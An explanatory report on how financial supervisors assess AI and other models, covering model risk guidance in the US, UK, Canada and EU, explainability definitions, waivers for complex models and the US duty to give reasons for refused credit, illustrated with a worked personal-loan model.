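# Meaningful transparency for AI in finance: what supervisors need to know about how models behave in use

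## What is financial supervision, and why does it depend on knowing how models behave?

Financial supervision is the work of public authorities that examine individual banks, insurers and other financial firms and can require them to change what they do. It differs from regulation, which is the writing of the rules, though one body often does both. A supervisor reads the figures and records a firm submits, questions its managers and inspects it on site. It can order the firm to hold more money against losses, repair a process or stop a line of business. In the United Kingdom, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, shares the work with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In the United States, several federal and state agencies share the work and call their inspectors examiners.

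Models now produce much of what a supervisor examines. A model here means a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates, scores, decisions or text. It may be a formula with a dozen terms or an AI system with billions of adjustable numbers. To judge a bank's loans, a supervisor has to judge the model that helped select them, usually from outside the bank and with material that the bank supplies. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute (FSI) at the Bank for International Settlements, cites the Swiss supervisor FINMA's point that a result cannot be critically assessed if nobody can understand, explain or reproduce it.

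### What supervisors want to know about a model

Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that the risks AI brings to finance are mostly ones supervisors already worried about. They sort these into risks to the individual firm, to its customers and to the financial system. These categories correspond to the aims of supervision, and each aim leads to different questions about the same model.

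Prudential supervisors assess whether a firm will stay solvent. Suppose a bank has £100 million of personal loans outstanding, its model puts the chance of default at 3%, and it expects to lose 60% of what a defaulting customer owes. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.60 × £100 million, or £1.8 million, and the bank allows for this when it sets interest rates. If 5% of the lending defaults instead, the loss is £3 million. The extra £1.2 million comes out of profit and, when profit runs out, out of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors do. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a similar risk for insurers, in which an AI system can misprice some groups of customers and leave the insurer with premiums too low to pay later claims.

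Supervision depends even more on knowing how models behave when a bank uses its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold. An error in that model can reduce the capital meant to absorb the resulting losses. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, warned in 2001 that a "black box" that bank staff do not understand well gives no confidence in the ratings it produces. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the later Basel III rules removed the most advanced modelling options for some kinds of risk and set minimum values for both inputs and outputs. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has nevertheless used machine learning to calculate capital for credit risk. A prudential supervisor therefore wants to know how the model's estimates compare with what later happened, whether they would remain accurate in a bad year, and when the bank itself would notice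 that they had failed.

Conduct supervisors check whether a firm treats its customers lawfully and fairly. A model can be accurate on average and still refuse people on grounds that the law forbids. The IAIS distinguishes this unlawful discrimination from lawful risk-based pricing, in which customers pay more because they are more likely to claim. To tell the two apart, a conduct supervisor needs to know how outcomes differ between groups of customers and why particular decisions were made. Conduct and prudential supervisors may disagree about the same model. The IAIS mentions pricing that exploits customers' reluctance to shop around at renewal. A model that prices this way might look healthy to someone interested only in solvency, because overcharging adds to the insurer's income.

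Supervisors are also concerned with the stability of the financial system as a whole. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what could happen when AI agents, which take actions as well as produce answers, respond to similar information at many firms at once. The committee concluded that they could amplify market swings and shortages of ready cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It was describing a risk, not an event that had occurred, but the risk means that examining firms one at a time may not be enough. A trading model could pass every test at its own bank and still add to a crash because forty other banks run something similar, so supervisors need information they can compare across firms.

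### How widely financial firms use AI

The latest official figures come from a Bank of England and FCA survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October. In total, 196 firms responded, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire. Some 86% of the firms were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The regulators cautioned that the surveys differ in scope and respondents, which limits comparison between years.

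The 86% is also a share of only the firms that chose to answer, since the survey was voluntary (Berchem, 2026, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*). The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* shows how much the choice of respondents matters. It cites a general business survey from early 2025 in which 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI, only months after the regulators had reported 75%. The general survey included property businesses, and across the economy larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. The regulators' figure is probably a poor guide to AI use at a small broker. However, a global survey also found high adoption, with four in five firms deploying AI at some level, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*.

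Most of this AI works out of the customer's sight. Operations and IT made up about 31% of the systems that UK firms reported in 2026, up from around 22% in 2024, and no other area exceeded 11% (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Generative AI, which produces text, code or images, accounted for 56% of all systems. The uses that reach customers most directly are older. Crisanto and colleagues single out support chatbots, fraud detection and underwriting (deciding whether to lend to or insure someone, and at what price).

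Agents have spread quickly, but firms give them little autonomy. Among the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to be using agents within a year to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

Firms rated about 7% of their AI systems as highly material, meaning important to the business or its customers, and this figure may be more useful to a supervisor than the total number of systems. The number of highly material systems has risen since 2024, but their share fell from 16% because the total grew faster. Ten firms accounted for 43% of all reported systems. Firms assign the ratings themselves, so a supervisor who looks only at the top 7% relies on their judgement about which models matter. The Bank of England and the PRA have made AI a supervisory priority for 2026, and JD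 Supra's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that this will involve questioning firms more closely about their AI risks and practices.

### One credit model, from proposal to retirement

Suppose a bank wants a model to help it decide on personal loan applications. The stages in this example are the usual ones, and the IAIS lists similar stages for insurers, from design to decommissioning.

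Someone at the bank first writes down the model's purpose, which is to estimate the chance that an applicant for a loan of up to £25,000 will fall three months behind within a year. This excludes mortgages and business loans, and a later reader can hold the bank to that limit. Analysts then assemble past loans and their outcomes, recording where each item of data came from, which cases they dropped and how they filled the gaps. These documents do not yet show how the model behaves.

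In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates closely fit the data on past loans. The developers can then observe how the model behaves, though only on historical data. They write up the method and its known weaknesses, and the IAIS suggests doing this with "model cards", which are short, structured descriptions of a model.

The model is then validated, which means checking critically whether it works as intended and where its limits lie. People who did not build the model should do this. They run the model on loans that the developers kept out of training, compare it with the bank's existing model, change the inputs slightly to see how much the outputs change, and try extreme or invalid cases. Their report records how the model behaved under test conditions that the bank chose. A committee then approves the model and sets conditions for its use. In this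 case, the bank will lend automatically where the estimated chance of default is below 5%, refuse above 8%, and send everyone in between to a member of staff.

Once the model goes live, it scores people whose outcomes nobody knows yet. The result for each applicant also depends on the website that collects their answers, the two cut-offs, and the staff, who can override the model's output in individual cases. The IAIS recommends keeping event logs of all meaningful activity and making them available to supervisors and auditors. Without these logs, nobody can later reconstruct what happened to a given applicant.

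Monitoring starts on the same day, but some results take longer than others. The bank can count refusals by the evening, but it needs a year to learn whether the model's estimates of default were right. It will never learn this for the people it refused, because it did not lend to them. Meanwhile, the applicants or the link between their circumstances and default may change, and either change is a form of drift.

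Eventually the bank retrains the model on newer loans, moves a cut-off or buys data from a different supplier. A significant change should trigger a new validation, with new documentation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change to an AI model, since some complex models update themselves as new data arrive. The IAIS is also concerned that responsibility may pass from the data scientist who launched the system to the business unit that runs it, and recommends a structured handover.

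A model still has effects after the bank retires it. Loans made using it stay on the bank's books for years, and a customer may complain about a refusal long after the bank has switched the model off. To answer the complaint, the bank needs the old version of the model, the data that went into it and the log.

### Documents, test results and behaviour in use

A supervisor who asks how the loan model behaves could receive any of three answers. Documented behaviour is the bank's written account of what the model does, on what data, for what purpose and within what limits. Test results come from running the model before the bank uses it. Observed behaviour is what the model does in use, together with the people and systems around it.

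All of these can be accurate and still conflict. The approval paper provides for a human decision on every applicant whose estimated chance of default is between 5% and 8%. The validators found that the model's estimates matched actual defaults on the loans they held back for testing. But the reviewers might have only two minutes for each case and accept nearly everyone, and half the applicants might come through a price-comparison site that hardly existed when the analysts gathered their data. A supervisor who read only the approval paper and the test results would learn what the bank intended and how the model performed on past loans, but not that the bank is making loans it did not mean to make.

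There is some evidence that firms are more likely to have written AI policies than to check how their systems behave. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that answered the 2026 survey in full had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reported periodic reviews of their systems. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported. The survey may also overstate how much monitoring takes place, because one policy can cover a whole firm but each system has to be monitored separately, and a firm that monitors only some of its systems could fairly report that it monitors.

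### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Official guidance mostly discusses the problem as explainability, while academic researchers tend to write about interpretability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish the two. Explainability is the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, such as why it recommended accepting an application. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, such as how it arrived at that recommendation.

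A decision tree, a branching set of if-then rules, is interpretable because a reader can follow an application from the top to the result. A deep neural network is not interpretable, but it is explainable in the sense that a separate method such as SHAP can estimate how much each input contributed to one of its outputs. By these definitions, every interpretable model is explainable, but the reverse is not true. Interpretability and explainability are both matters of degree, so a supervisor may well conclude that a model is explainable "to a certain extent". How much is enough depends on the use and on who is asking.

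The FSI paper treats transparency as a precondition for supervisory assessment. Transparency depends partly on whether the firm built the model or licensed it from a vendor, and on whether the source is open. The paper adds that a regulator without a full view of the surrounding system may be unable to assess explainability at all. The IAIS defines transparency more simply, as accessible information about how an AI system is used. Transparency in this sense is independent of explainability, so a bank can be transparent about a model that nobody can explain.

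Official bodies do not agree on what explainability means, as the definitions that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect make clear.

| Body | Meaning of explainability | Who has to understand |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies (2021) | How an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs | No particular reader |
| OECD, the club of mostly rich countries | People can understand how the system reached an outcome, from easy-to-understand information | Those whom the outcome affects |
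| IAIS (2025) | Insight into how the system makes decisions or predictions | Varies with the recipient |
| PRA (2023) | The degree to which people can understand the model's workings in non-technical terms | A reader without technical training |

One of the US agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also has its own definition, which refers to reasonable understanding by bank personnel. The US standards body NIST reverses the FSI's two terms, using explainability for how a system made a decision and interpretability for why. The loan model might meet the US agencies' definition, because the bank's analysts could trace its inputs to its outputs well enough, but not the OECD's, because a refused applicant could not understand the result. In its 2023 principles for banks, the PRA also expects model risk, the potential for harm from wrong or misused models, to be higher where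 a model's output is difficult to anticipate from its input. Supervisors can test this criterion, which concerns behaviour more than explanation.

The IAIS says that supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems "meaningfully", especially when those outcomes affect consumers, solvency or legal compliance. It describes a meaningful explanation as one that gives "understandable, transparent and relevant insights" into how the system makes decisions or predictions. The relevant information depends on the recipient. A policyholder might receive, on request, a plain list of the main factors behind a premium. Auditors and supervisors need more technical information, such as how the insurer collected and processed the data, which inputs carry the most weight, why the developers made their technical choices and what controls apply to the system.

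In one of the IAIS's sample explanations, a driver learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. The driver may find that useful, but it would not help a supervisor find out whether the insurer underprices young drivers as a group, the kind of prudential failure the IAIS warns about. An explanation can also be understandable and relevant without being true of the model. The IAIS accepts that explanation tools have limitations and expects insurers to document them. A supervisor still needs something to check the explanation against, but most of the technical information on the IAIS's list describes how the insurer built and governs the system. The main exception is the event logs, which record what the system did.

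## What must a firm be able to justify about a model?

A supervisor who wants to check an explanation usually starts by questioning the people who built, approved and run the model. The questions those people must be able to answer depend largely on the rules for model risk management, which is how a firm develops, validates, approves, monitors and retires its models. The rules differ between countries, and the United States loosened its own in April 2026, but they all lead to much the same questions. A firm should know what the model is for, what data went into it, why the developers chose the method, where the model stops working, what evidence shows that it works, what has changed since approval, and who is accountable for it.

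### What a firm has to defend under questioning

Everything else a firm must justify about a model depends on the model's purpose. The bank in the earlier example meant its loan model only for personal loans. Under *Guideline E-23*, which Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) will apply from May 2027, a model's owner should define its scope and how the firm will use its outputs. The PRA goes further in *Model risk management principles for banks* and expects a bank's inventory, the central list of its models, to record the intended use of each model "with a comparison to its actual use". If the bank's card division has started using the loan model to set credit limits, the inventory should show this, and the bank then has to justify an untested use.

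OSFI says data should be accurate, representative of the people or assets the model will assess, compliant with privacy and other law, traceable to a source, and up to date. The influx of applicants from the price-comparison site would leave the loan model's data unrepresentative. OSFI adds that these properties are partly meant to make the model easier to explain. For example, attributing a refusal to an input helps an analyst little if nobody recorded where the input came from.

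The developers also have to defend their choice of method. The PRA expects published research or accepted industry practice to support the technique, where either exists, and expects the bank to compare the model's output with alternatives where possible. A developer who chose several hundred decision trees over a simple scorecard should therefore be able to say how much better the trees performed, and on which loans.

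A model's known limits are harder to define. The PRA defines a model's operating boundaries as the range of data that developers used to estimate its parameters. A bank should assume that model risk is higher outside that range. If all the loans in the data date from years when unemployment stayed below 6%, the bank has little basis for claiming that the estimates would hold at 9%. The PRA expects the board to understand these boundaries for the most material models, and what would happen if those models performed badly.

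Validation provides part of the evidence that the model works. OSFI wants reviewers who are independent of the developers, tests in the live system, and a check that the live data are consistent with the development data. The last two can catch simple mistakes that a test on historical loans would miss, such as a website that records monthly income where the model expects annual income.

OSFI treats a new data source, or a change to an algorithm, parameter, data definition or supporting operational component, as a reason for a new review. It also expects firms to have a process for AI models that adjust their own parameters. The PRA leaves each bank to set criteria for which changes are material, so a supervisor may need to read those criteria before the list of changes. For example, a bank could move the loan model's automatic-approval cut-off from 5% to 6% and accept many more borrowers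 without recording a change to the model.

Finally, someone must be accountable for the result. The PRA expects a bank to give one senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management and to write this into that person's formal statement of responsibilities. Owners, developers and users keep their own duties. The staff who review borderline loan applications are users, so the PRA holds them accountable for taking a model's known limitations into account, which they may not have time to do in two minutes per case.

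### The US guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly replaced the model risk guidance that banks had used for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

The agencies define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that draws on theory from statistics, economics or finance and produces numerical estimates from input data. They exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software with no such theory behind it. The definition covers the loan model's estimate of default, but arguably not the cut-offs at 5% and 8%, which are simple rules. Because the cut-offs decide who gets a loan, an examiner who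 wants to understand the bank's lending has to look at them as well as the estimate.

How much work a bank should do on a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how far the bank's business decisions depend on the output, and a bank can measure it by the size of the portfolio. Models used to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank as more material because of their purpose. The bank considers materiality together with the model's inherent risk, which rises with complexity, the number of critical assumptions and poor data. If it classes a model as immaterial, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for signs that it is becoming important. Customers count in this scheme only through the bank's own business. OSFI, by contrast, includes the impact on customers among its rating factors, and the PRA includes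 the number of customers. A small loan book could be immaterial to a very large bank but still matter greatly to the tens of thousands of people who apply.

The agencies also ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Standing is the hardest of these to judge from an organisation chart, so a supervisor might learn more by asking for the last three models that the validators delayed, restricted or stopped.

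Validation has three parts in the US guidance, and the loan model can illustrate each of them.

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the design, including the main assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' own tests. The agencies accept that for some models an evaluation of the theory may be less practical than interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. This matters for machine learning, where developers often have no theory of why people default.
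- **Outcomes analysis** compares outputs with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average 3% chance of default, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently of one another, the standard deviation would be about 17 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), so chance alone would almost never produce 380. In reality a recession hits many borrowers at once, and the bank would have to work out whether the model was wrong or the year was bad.
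- **Ongoing monitoring** checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change. If it does not, the bank may rebuild it or apply an overlay, a general adjustment on top of the model's outputs.

Validation generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it, in which case the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

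The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The OCC (2025) already counted banks below that size as community banks. The guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank that has many complex models or does business beyond traditional community banking.

The agencies state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with it. Under a footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the change is a deliberate departure from past practice, since examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law. An examiner who finds that a bank has no inventory of its models can no longer object on that ground alone,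 but would have to connect the missing inventory to an unsafe practice. Separate limits on supervisory criticism may make this harder.

The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a credit model that uses machine learning but not a language model that summarises loan files. The agencies say that a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance does not cover, so excluded systems still need controls. They also announced a request for information on banks' use of AI.

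*Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion article in American Banker, attributes the exclusion to how fast the technology changes, saying no fixed framework could keep up. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, also in American Banker, complains that bankers must now sort out many of the problems themselves, especially with agents. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies.

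Supervisors have asked about these systems despite the exclusion. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026) reported in October that three leading US regulators were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether the banks could control increasingly autonomous systems (*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a separate framework aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI.

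### What the United States changed from 2011

Much of the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), or SR 11-7, survives, including effective challenge, the three parts of validation, and the warning that a sound model can do harm if a bank misuses it. The changes mostly reduce what a bank has to be able to show.

The definition is narrower than in 2011, when a model was any "quantitative method, system, or approach" that met the other conditions. The new definition adds the word "complex". The older one also expressly covered methods that relied on expert judgement for their inputs, as long as the output was a number. The guidance now covers a narrower range of banks too. SR 11-7 applied "as appropriate" to every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size and complexity.

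SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year. Under the 2026 guidance, the timing of reviews depends on the model's purpose and method, how often it changes and other practical constraints. Annual reviews of a stable model may well have wasted effort, and a fast-changing model probably needs more than one review a year. But the annual rule gave examiners a clear deadline to ask about.

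The change to documentation probably matters most to a supervisor. The 2011 text called for documentation detailed enough that people "unfamiliar with a model", as an examiner would be, could understand how it operates, its limitations and its main assumptions. The 2026 text has only a short paragraph on documentation, in which the agencies note that adequate documentation helps with continuity and with tracking recommendations. Similarly, the 2011 text said that banks "should maintain" an inventory, but the agencies now describe keeping one as "common industry practice".

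The guidance has also become less specific about who is responsible. SR 11-7 made the board of directors and senior management responsible for setting a bank-wide approach, and told board members to make sure that model risk stayed within their tolerance. The 2026 guidance asks for clear roles and accountability but doesn't mention a bank's board. SR 11-7 also said that validators should generally be people with no responsibility for the model and no stake in whether it was found valid. The agencies now say that the quality of validation depends more on the rigour of the review than on organisational structure. That is true, but outsiders can check a reporting line more easily than rigour.

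Explainability almost disappeared from the US texts at the same time. A 2021 booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, required a bank with a hard-to-evaluate model to determine whether the model's level of explainability suited its use. Examiners were to check whether the bank's model ratings took explainability into account. The OCC rescinded the booklet in April 2026, together with its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The new guidance does not use the word "explainability", and mentions interpretability only as one possible way to assess a design. Consumer law, however, still requires US banks to give reasons to the applicants they reject.

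### How other authorities differ

The PRA's expectations apply to fewer banks than a reader of the US guidance might expect, but they cover more kinds of model. The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023), in effect since May 2024, applies to UK banks and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. At those firms it covers every model that informs business decisions, whatever the technology. Its definition of a model includes qualitative as well as quantitative outputs, so a language model that writes a credit assessment can count as a model under *SS1/23* even though it falls outside the US guidance. The PRA also lists explainability, interpretability and potential bias among the factors that may raise a model's complexity rating, and a higher rating means closer validation.

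SS1/23 is a supervisory statement, not a law, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes it as a live expectation "with enforcement bite". The PRA (2026) states that the expectations in SS1/23 are not conditions for internal model approval. Under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), the same firms should now also assess their management of stress-test models against those expectations.

Canada has gone furthest in making explainability part of the ordinary process of managing models. OSFI published its final guideline on 11 September 2025, according to Blakes' *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated banks and insurers. During the consultation, firms asked for more guidance on explainability, and OSFI added it throughout the life of a model. The owner considers how much explanation the use requires,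 the developer works to that requirement, and an independent reviewer checks that the outputs are "appropriately explainable". Before launch, the firm reviews the requirement again and gives explanations to the people who need them. The guideline does not prohibit any particular modelling approach, according to Mondaq's *OSFI Quarterly Release Updates for Capital Adequacy*.

In the euro area, the European Central Bank's guide to internal models covers only the models banks use to calculate capital. It carries more weight than ordinary guidance because it sets out how the ECB interprets binding EU capital rules. In 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning, which requires such models to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity. The underlying law also requires estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite two Dutch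 supervisors on why this is hard for some AI models to meet, since a model may produce a result that looks odd and still estimate the risk better than a traditional model.

The IAIS paper advises national supervisors on applying existing principles to insurers and does not bind insurers directly. In August 2025 the European insurance authority, EIOPA, published an opinion on insurers' AI systems that the EU's AI Act does not classify as high-risk. The opinion is also addressed to supervisors, and in it EIOPA expects insurers to be able to explain outcomes meaningfully, in proportion to the risk.

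Singapore's central bank and supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has relied on principles for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency (FEAT). Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, under these principles, customers should be able to ask about AI decisions, appeal against them and request a review. In November 2025, MAS consulted on wider guidelines for managing AI risk.

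### The EU AI Act and credit scoring

The EU's AI Act is binding law and applies to credit scoring by any kind of firm. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it assesses individuals' creditworthiness or sets their credit score, unless it is used to detect fraud. This category does not cover lending to companies. The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they are used for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance.

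Most duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system or has it developed and puts it into use under its own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is both the provider and the deployer, the Act's word for a user. As provider, the bank must run a risk management process, use suitable data, prepare technical documentation, design the system to keep logs automatically, and meet standards of accuracy and robustness. It must also make human oversight possible and make the system transparent enough for a deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. As deployer, the bank must monitor the system, keep the logs, assign competent people to oversee it, and assess its effect on fundamental rights before use. A person affected by a decision may also ask for an explanation.

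These duties overlap heavily with what banks already do under model risk management. The main additions are the automatic logs and the rights assessment.

The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them for credit scoring to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, European lenders must still comply with banking and consumer rules, and respect people's general right under EU data protection law not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing.

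| Text | Covers | Legal force | On explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC, 2026 | Mainly US banks above $30 billion; no generative or agentic AI | Non-binding | No explicit expectation |
| PRA, SS1/23 | UK firms with internal model approval; all their models | Supervisory expectation | Can raise a model's complexity rating |
| OSFI, E-23 | Canada's federally regulated financial firms, from May 2027 | Supervisory expectation | Requirement set by use and checked at each stage |
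| ECB guide | Capital models at euro area banks | Interpretation of binding rules | Adequate explainability; performance must justify complexity |
| IAIS paper | Insurers, through their supervisors | Advice to supervisors | Meaningful explanation, fitted to the recipient |
| EIOPA opinion | EU insurers' AI that is not high-risk | Opinion to supervisors | Meaningful explanation, in proportion to risk |
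| MAS FEAT principles | Singapore's financial firms | Non-binding principles | Channels for customers to query and appeal |
| EU AI Act | Credit scoring of individuals; life and health insurance pricing | Law, from December 2027 for these uses | Deployers must be able to interpret outputs |

### May a firm use a model it cannot fully explain?

None of the texts in the table bans complex models outright, and few say how much explanation is enough. A rule that a firm must explain how a model reached its result would, if read strictly, exclude deep neural networks, since nobody can conclusively attribute their outputs to particular combinations of inputs. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also note that the risk-based approach makes explainability matter most for the models that lack it, because a complex model in an important use gets a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements.

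Their own proposal is to allow some exceptions. The first step, which the European Banking Authority suggested in 2023, is to avoid unnecessary complexity. A developer who prefers a complex model would have to show how much it improves on simpler challenger models run on the same cases, across scenarios with substantially different inputs. If the complex model's performance is "unambiguously and significantly better", the supervisor could let the firm use it even though it does not fully meet the explainability standard. They argue that banning such models would deprive banks and insurers of tools that might manage risk and serve customers better.

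The waiver would come with conditions. The model could fall only a limited way short of the standard, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is. The firm would frequently test whether the model gives consistent results, sometimes using outside parties, and would monitor its outputs. It might also need stronger data controls and more human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme situations. Where the stakes for the firm or its customers were high, the firm would have to be ready to stop using the model quickly.

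These safeguards are reasonable, but they are weaker substitutes for understanding than they may look. A repeatability test shows only that a model gives the same answer under the same conditions, and that answer can be wrong every time. A circuit breaker needs a trigger, so somebody has to anticipate what failure would look like. Monitoring outcomes can reveal a problem only once the outcomes arrive, which takes a year for the loan model. The bank also needs a replacement if it has to switch the model off, which is a good reason to keep a simpler model running alongside it.

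For models that calculate regulatory capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a tighter compromise. Supervisors could allow complex models only for certain risks and exposures, or apply a stricter output floor, a lower limit on the figure a bank can use from its own model. Suppose the regulator's standard method puts a portfolio's risk-weighted assets at £100 million and the bank's complex model puts them at £55 million. With a minimum capital ratio of 8%, the bank would need £8 million of capital under the standard method and £4.4 million under its own model. The Basel III floor, 72.5% of the standard figure, would raise the bank's requirement under its own model to £5.8 million. The proposal gives no number for a stricter floor, but a floor of 85% for models that are hard to explain, for example, would raise the requirement to £6.8 million. Basel applies the floor to a bank's total risk-weighted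 assets, so this single-portfolio example is a simplification.

A floor works even if nobody finds the error. It limits how far a wrong model can reduce the bank's capital, but it does not help an applicant whom the same model wrongly refuses. A supervisor could therefore accept a floor as the solution to a solvency problem and still have no way to address poor conduct.

Some authorities are stricter. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says a firm must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. The IAIS suggests that insurers could restrict themselves to simple, explainable systems, or use complex systems only to challenge and refine traditional models. Where the risk is high or the explanation tools are weak, it suggests considering a simpler model. OSFI is more permissive. Its guideline lets a firm approve a model with known weaknesses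 if it has compensating controls in place or if the people responsible justify the use, which is fairly close to letting the firm grant itself a waiver.

The argument for waivers assumes that complex models perform better, but the evidence is mixed. In *Understanding the performance of machine learning models to predict credit default*, Alonso and Carbó (2021) compared several methods on data from a large Spanish bank. Machine-learning models were better than a standard logistic regression at ranking borrowers by risk and estimating their chance of default, but the more complex algorithms did not always predict better than the less complex ones. Alonso and Carbó also estimated how much capital the bank would need under each method. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reduced the requirement by 12.4% to 17% compared with a simpler regression, or by £1.0 million to £1.4 million on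 a requirement of £8 million.

A bank has an interest in such a saving, but for a supervisor it is a benefit only if the lower estimates of risk are right, including in a recession, which the data may not cover. The result also comes from only one bank, and the complex model was compared with a fairly basic regression. A better test would compare it with the best interpretable model that a capable team can build.

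Rudin and Radin (2019), in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?*, describe such a case. The credit-scoring company FICO had released data on home-equity borrowers for a competition in which entrants were to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead built a fully interpretable model, which predicted about as well as the black boxes. But this is a single dataset, with inputs that FICO had already refined, and complex methods may have a larger advantage on raw transaction records or text. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge doubt about whether complex models are more accurate, citing a report by OSFI and Canada's Global Risk Institute which found that they may not always be. They also cite work on credit default that proposes to improve both accuracy and interpretability by constraining a model's internal logic during training. For instance, a developer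 might prevent the model from ever lowering a borrower's estimated risk because of a missed payment.

Banning black-box models would not guarantee that anyone understood the interpretable models that replaced them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once, so a scorecard with two hundred rules may be interpretable in principle but too complex for anyone to follow in practice.

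Estimating the improvement's value in pounds also helps. In the earlier example, the bank lent £100 million and expected to lose 60% of what each defaulting customer owed. If a complex model reduced the default rate from 3% to 2.8% with the same volume of lending, the bank would save about £120,000 a year. That might not cover the cost of the extra validation, and would be a poor reason to give up the ability to explain refusals. At a bank with £50 billion of similar loans, the same improvement would save £60 million a year, and the bank would argue much harder for the model.

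On this evidence, a supervisor has good reason to ask for a comparison with a strong interpretable model before considering any waiver, and to distrust a general claim that more complex models perform better. The case for a waiver is probably strongest in fraud detection, where the firm often learns within weeks whether an alert was right and can reverse many of its mistakes. It is much weaker for a 25-year mortgage, where problems with the model could take years to show up.

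## What must a firm be able to say about a single decision?

Customers have a legal right to reasons that supervisors cannot waive, even if they relax their own expectations about explainability. A US bank that refuses someone a loan has to tell them why, whatever kind of model it used, and EU data protection law leads to a similar duty. A bank can only give reasons it knows, so these duties also set a minimum for what it must be able to find out about its own model.

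### The duty to give reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion or age. It also requires them to give specific reasons when they take "adverse action" against someone, which includes refusing a loan, closing an account, worsening its terms or refusing to raise a credit limit. Lenders can send the reasons in an adverse action notice or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Lenders that have to explain their refusals are less likely to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can correct a mistake or improve their credit.

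Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a notice to give the principal reasons for the decision. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of the lender's internal standards is not enough. Under the official interpretations of the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

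When a lender relies on a credit score, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, usually no more than four, in order of importance. This disclosure does not satisfy ECOA, because the factors that lowered the score may not be the reasons for the refusal.

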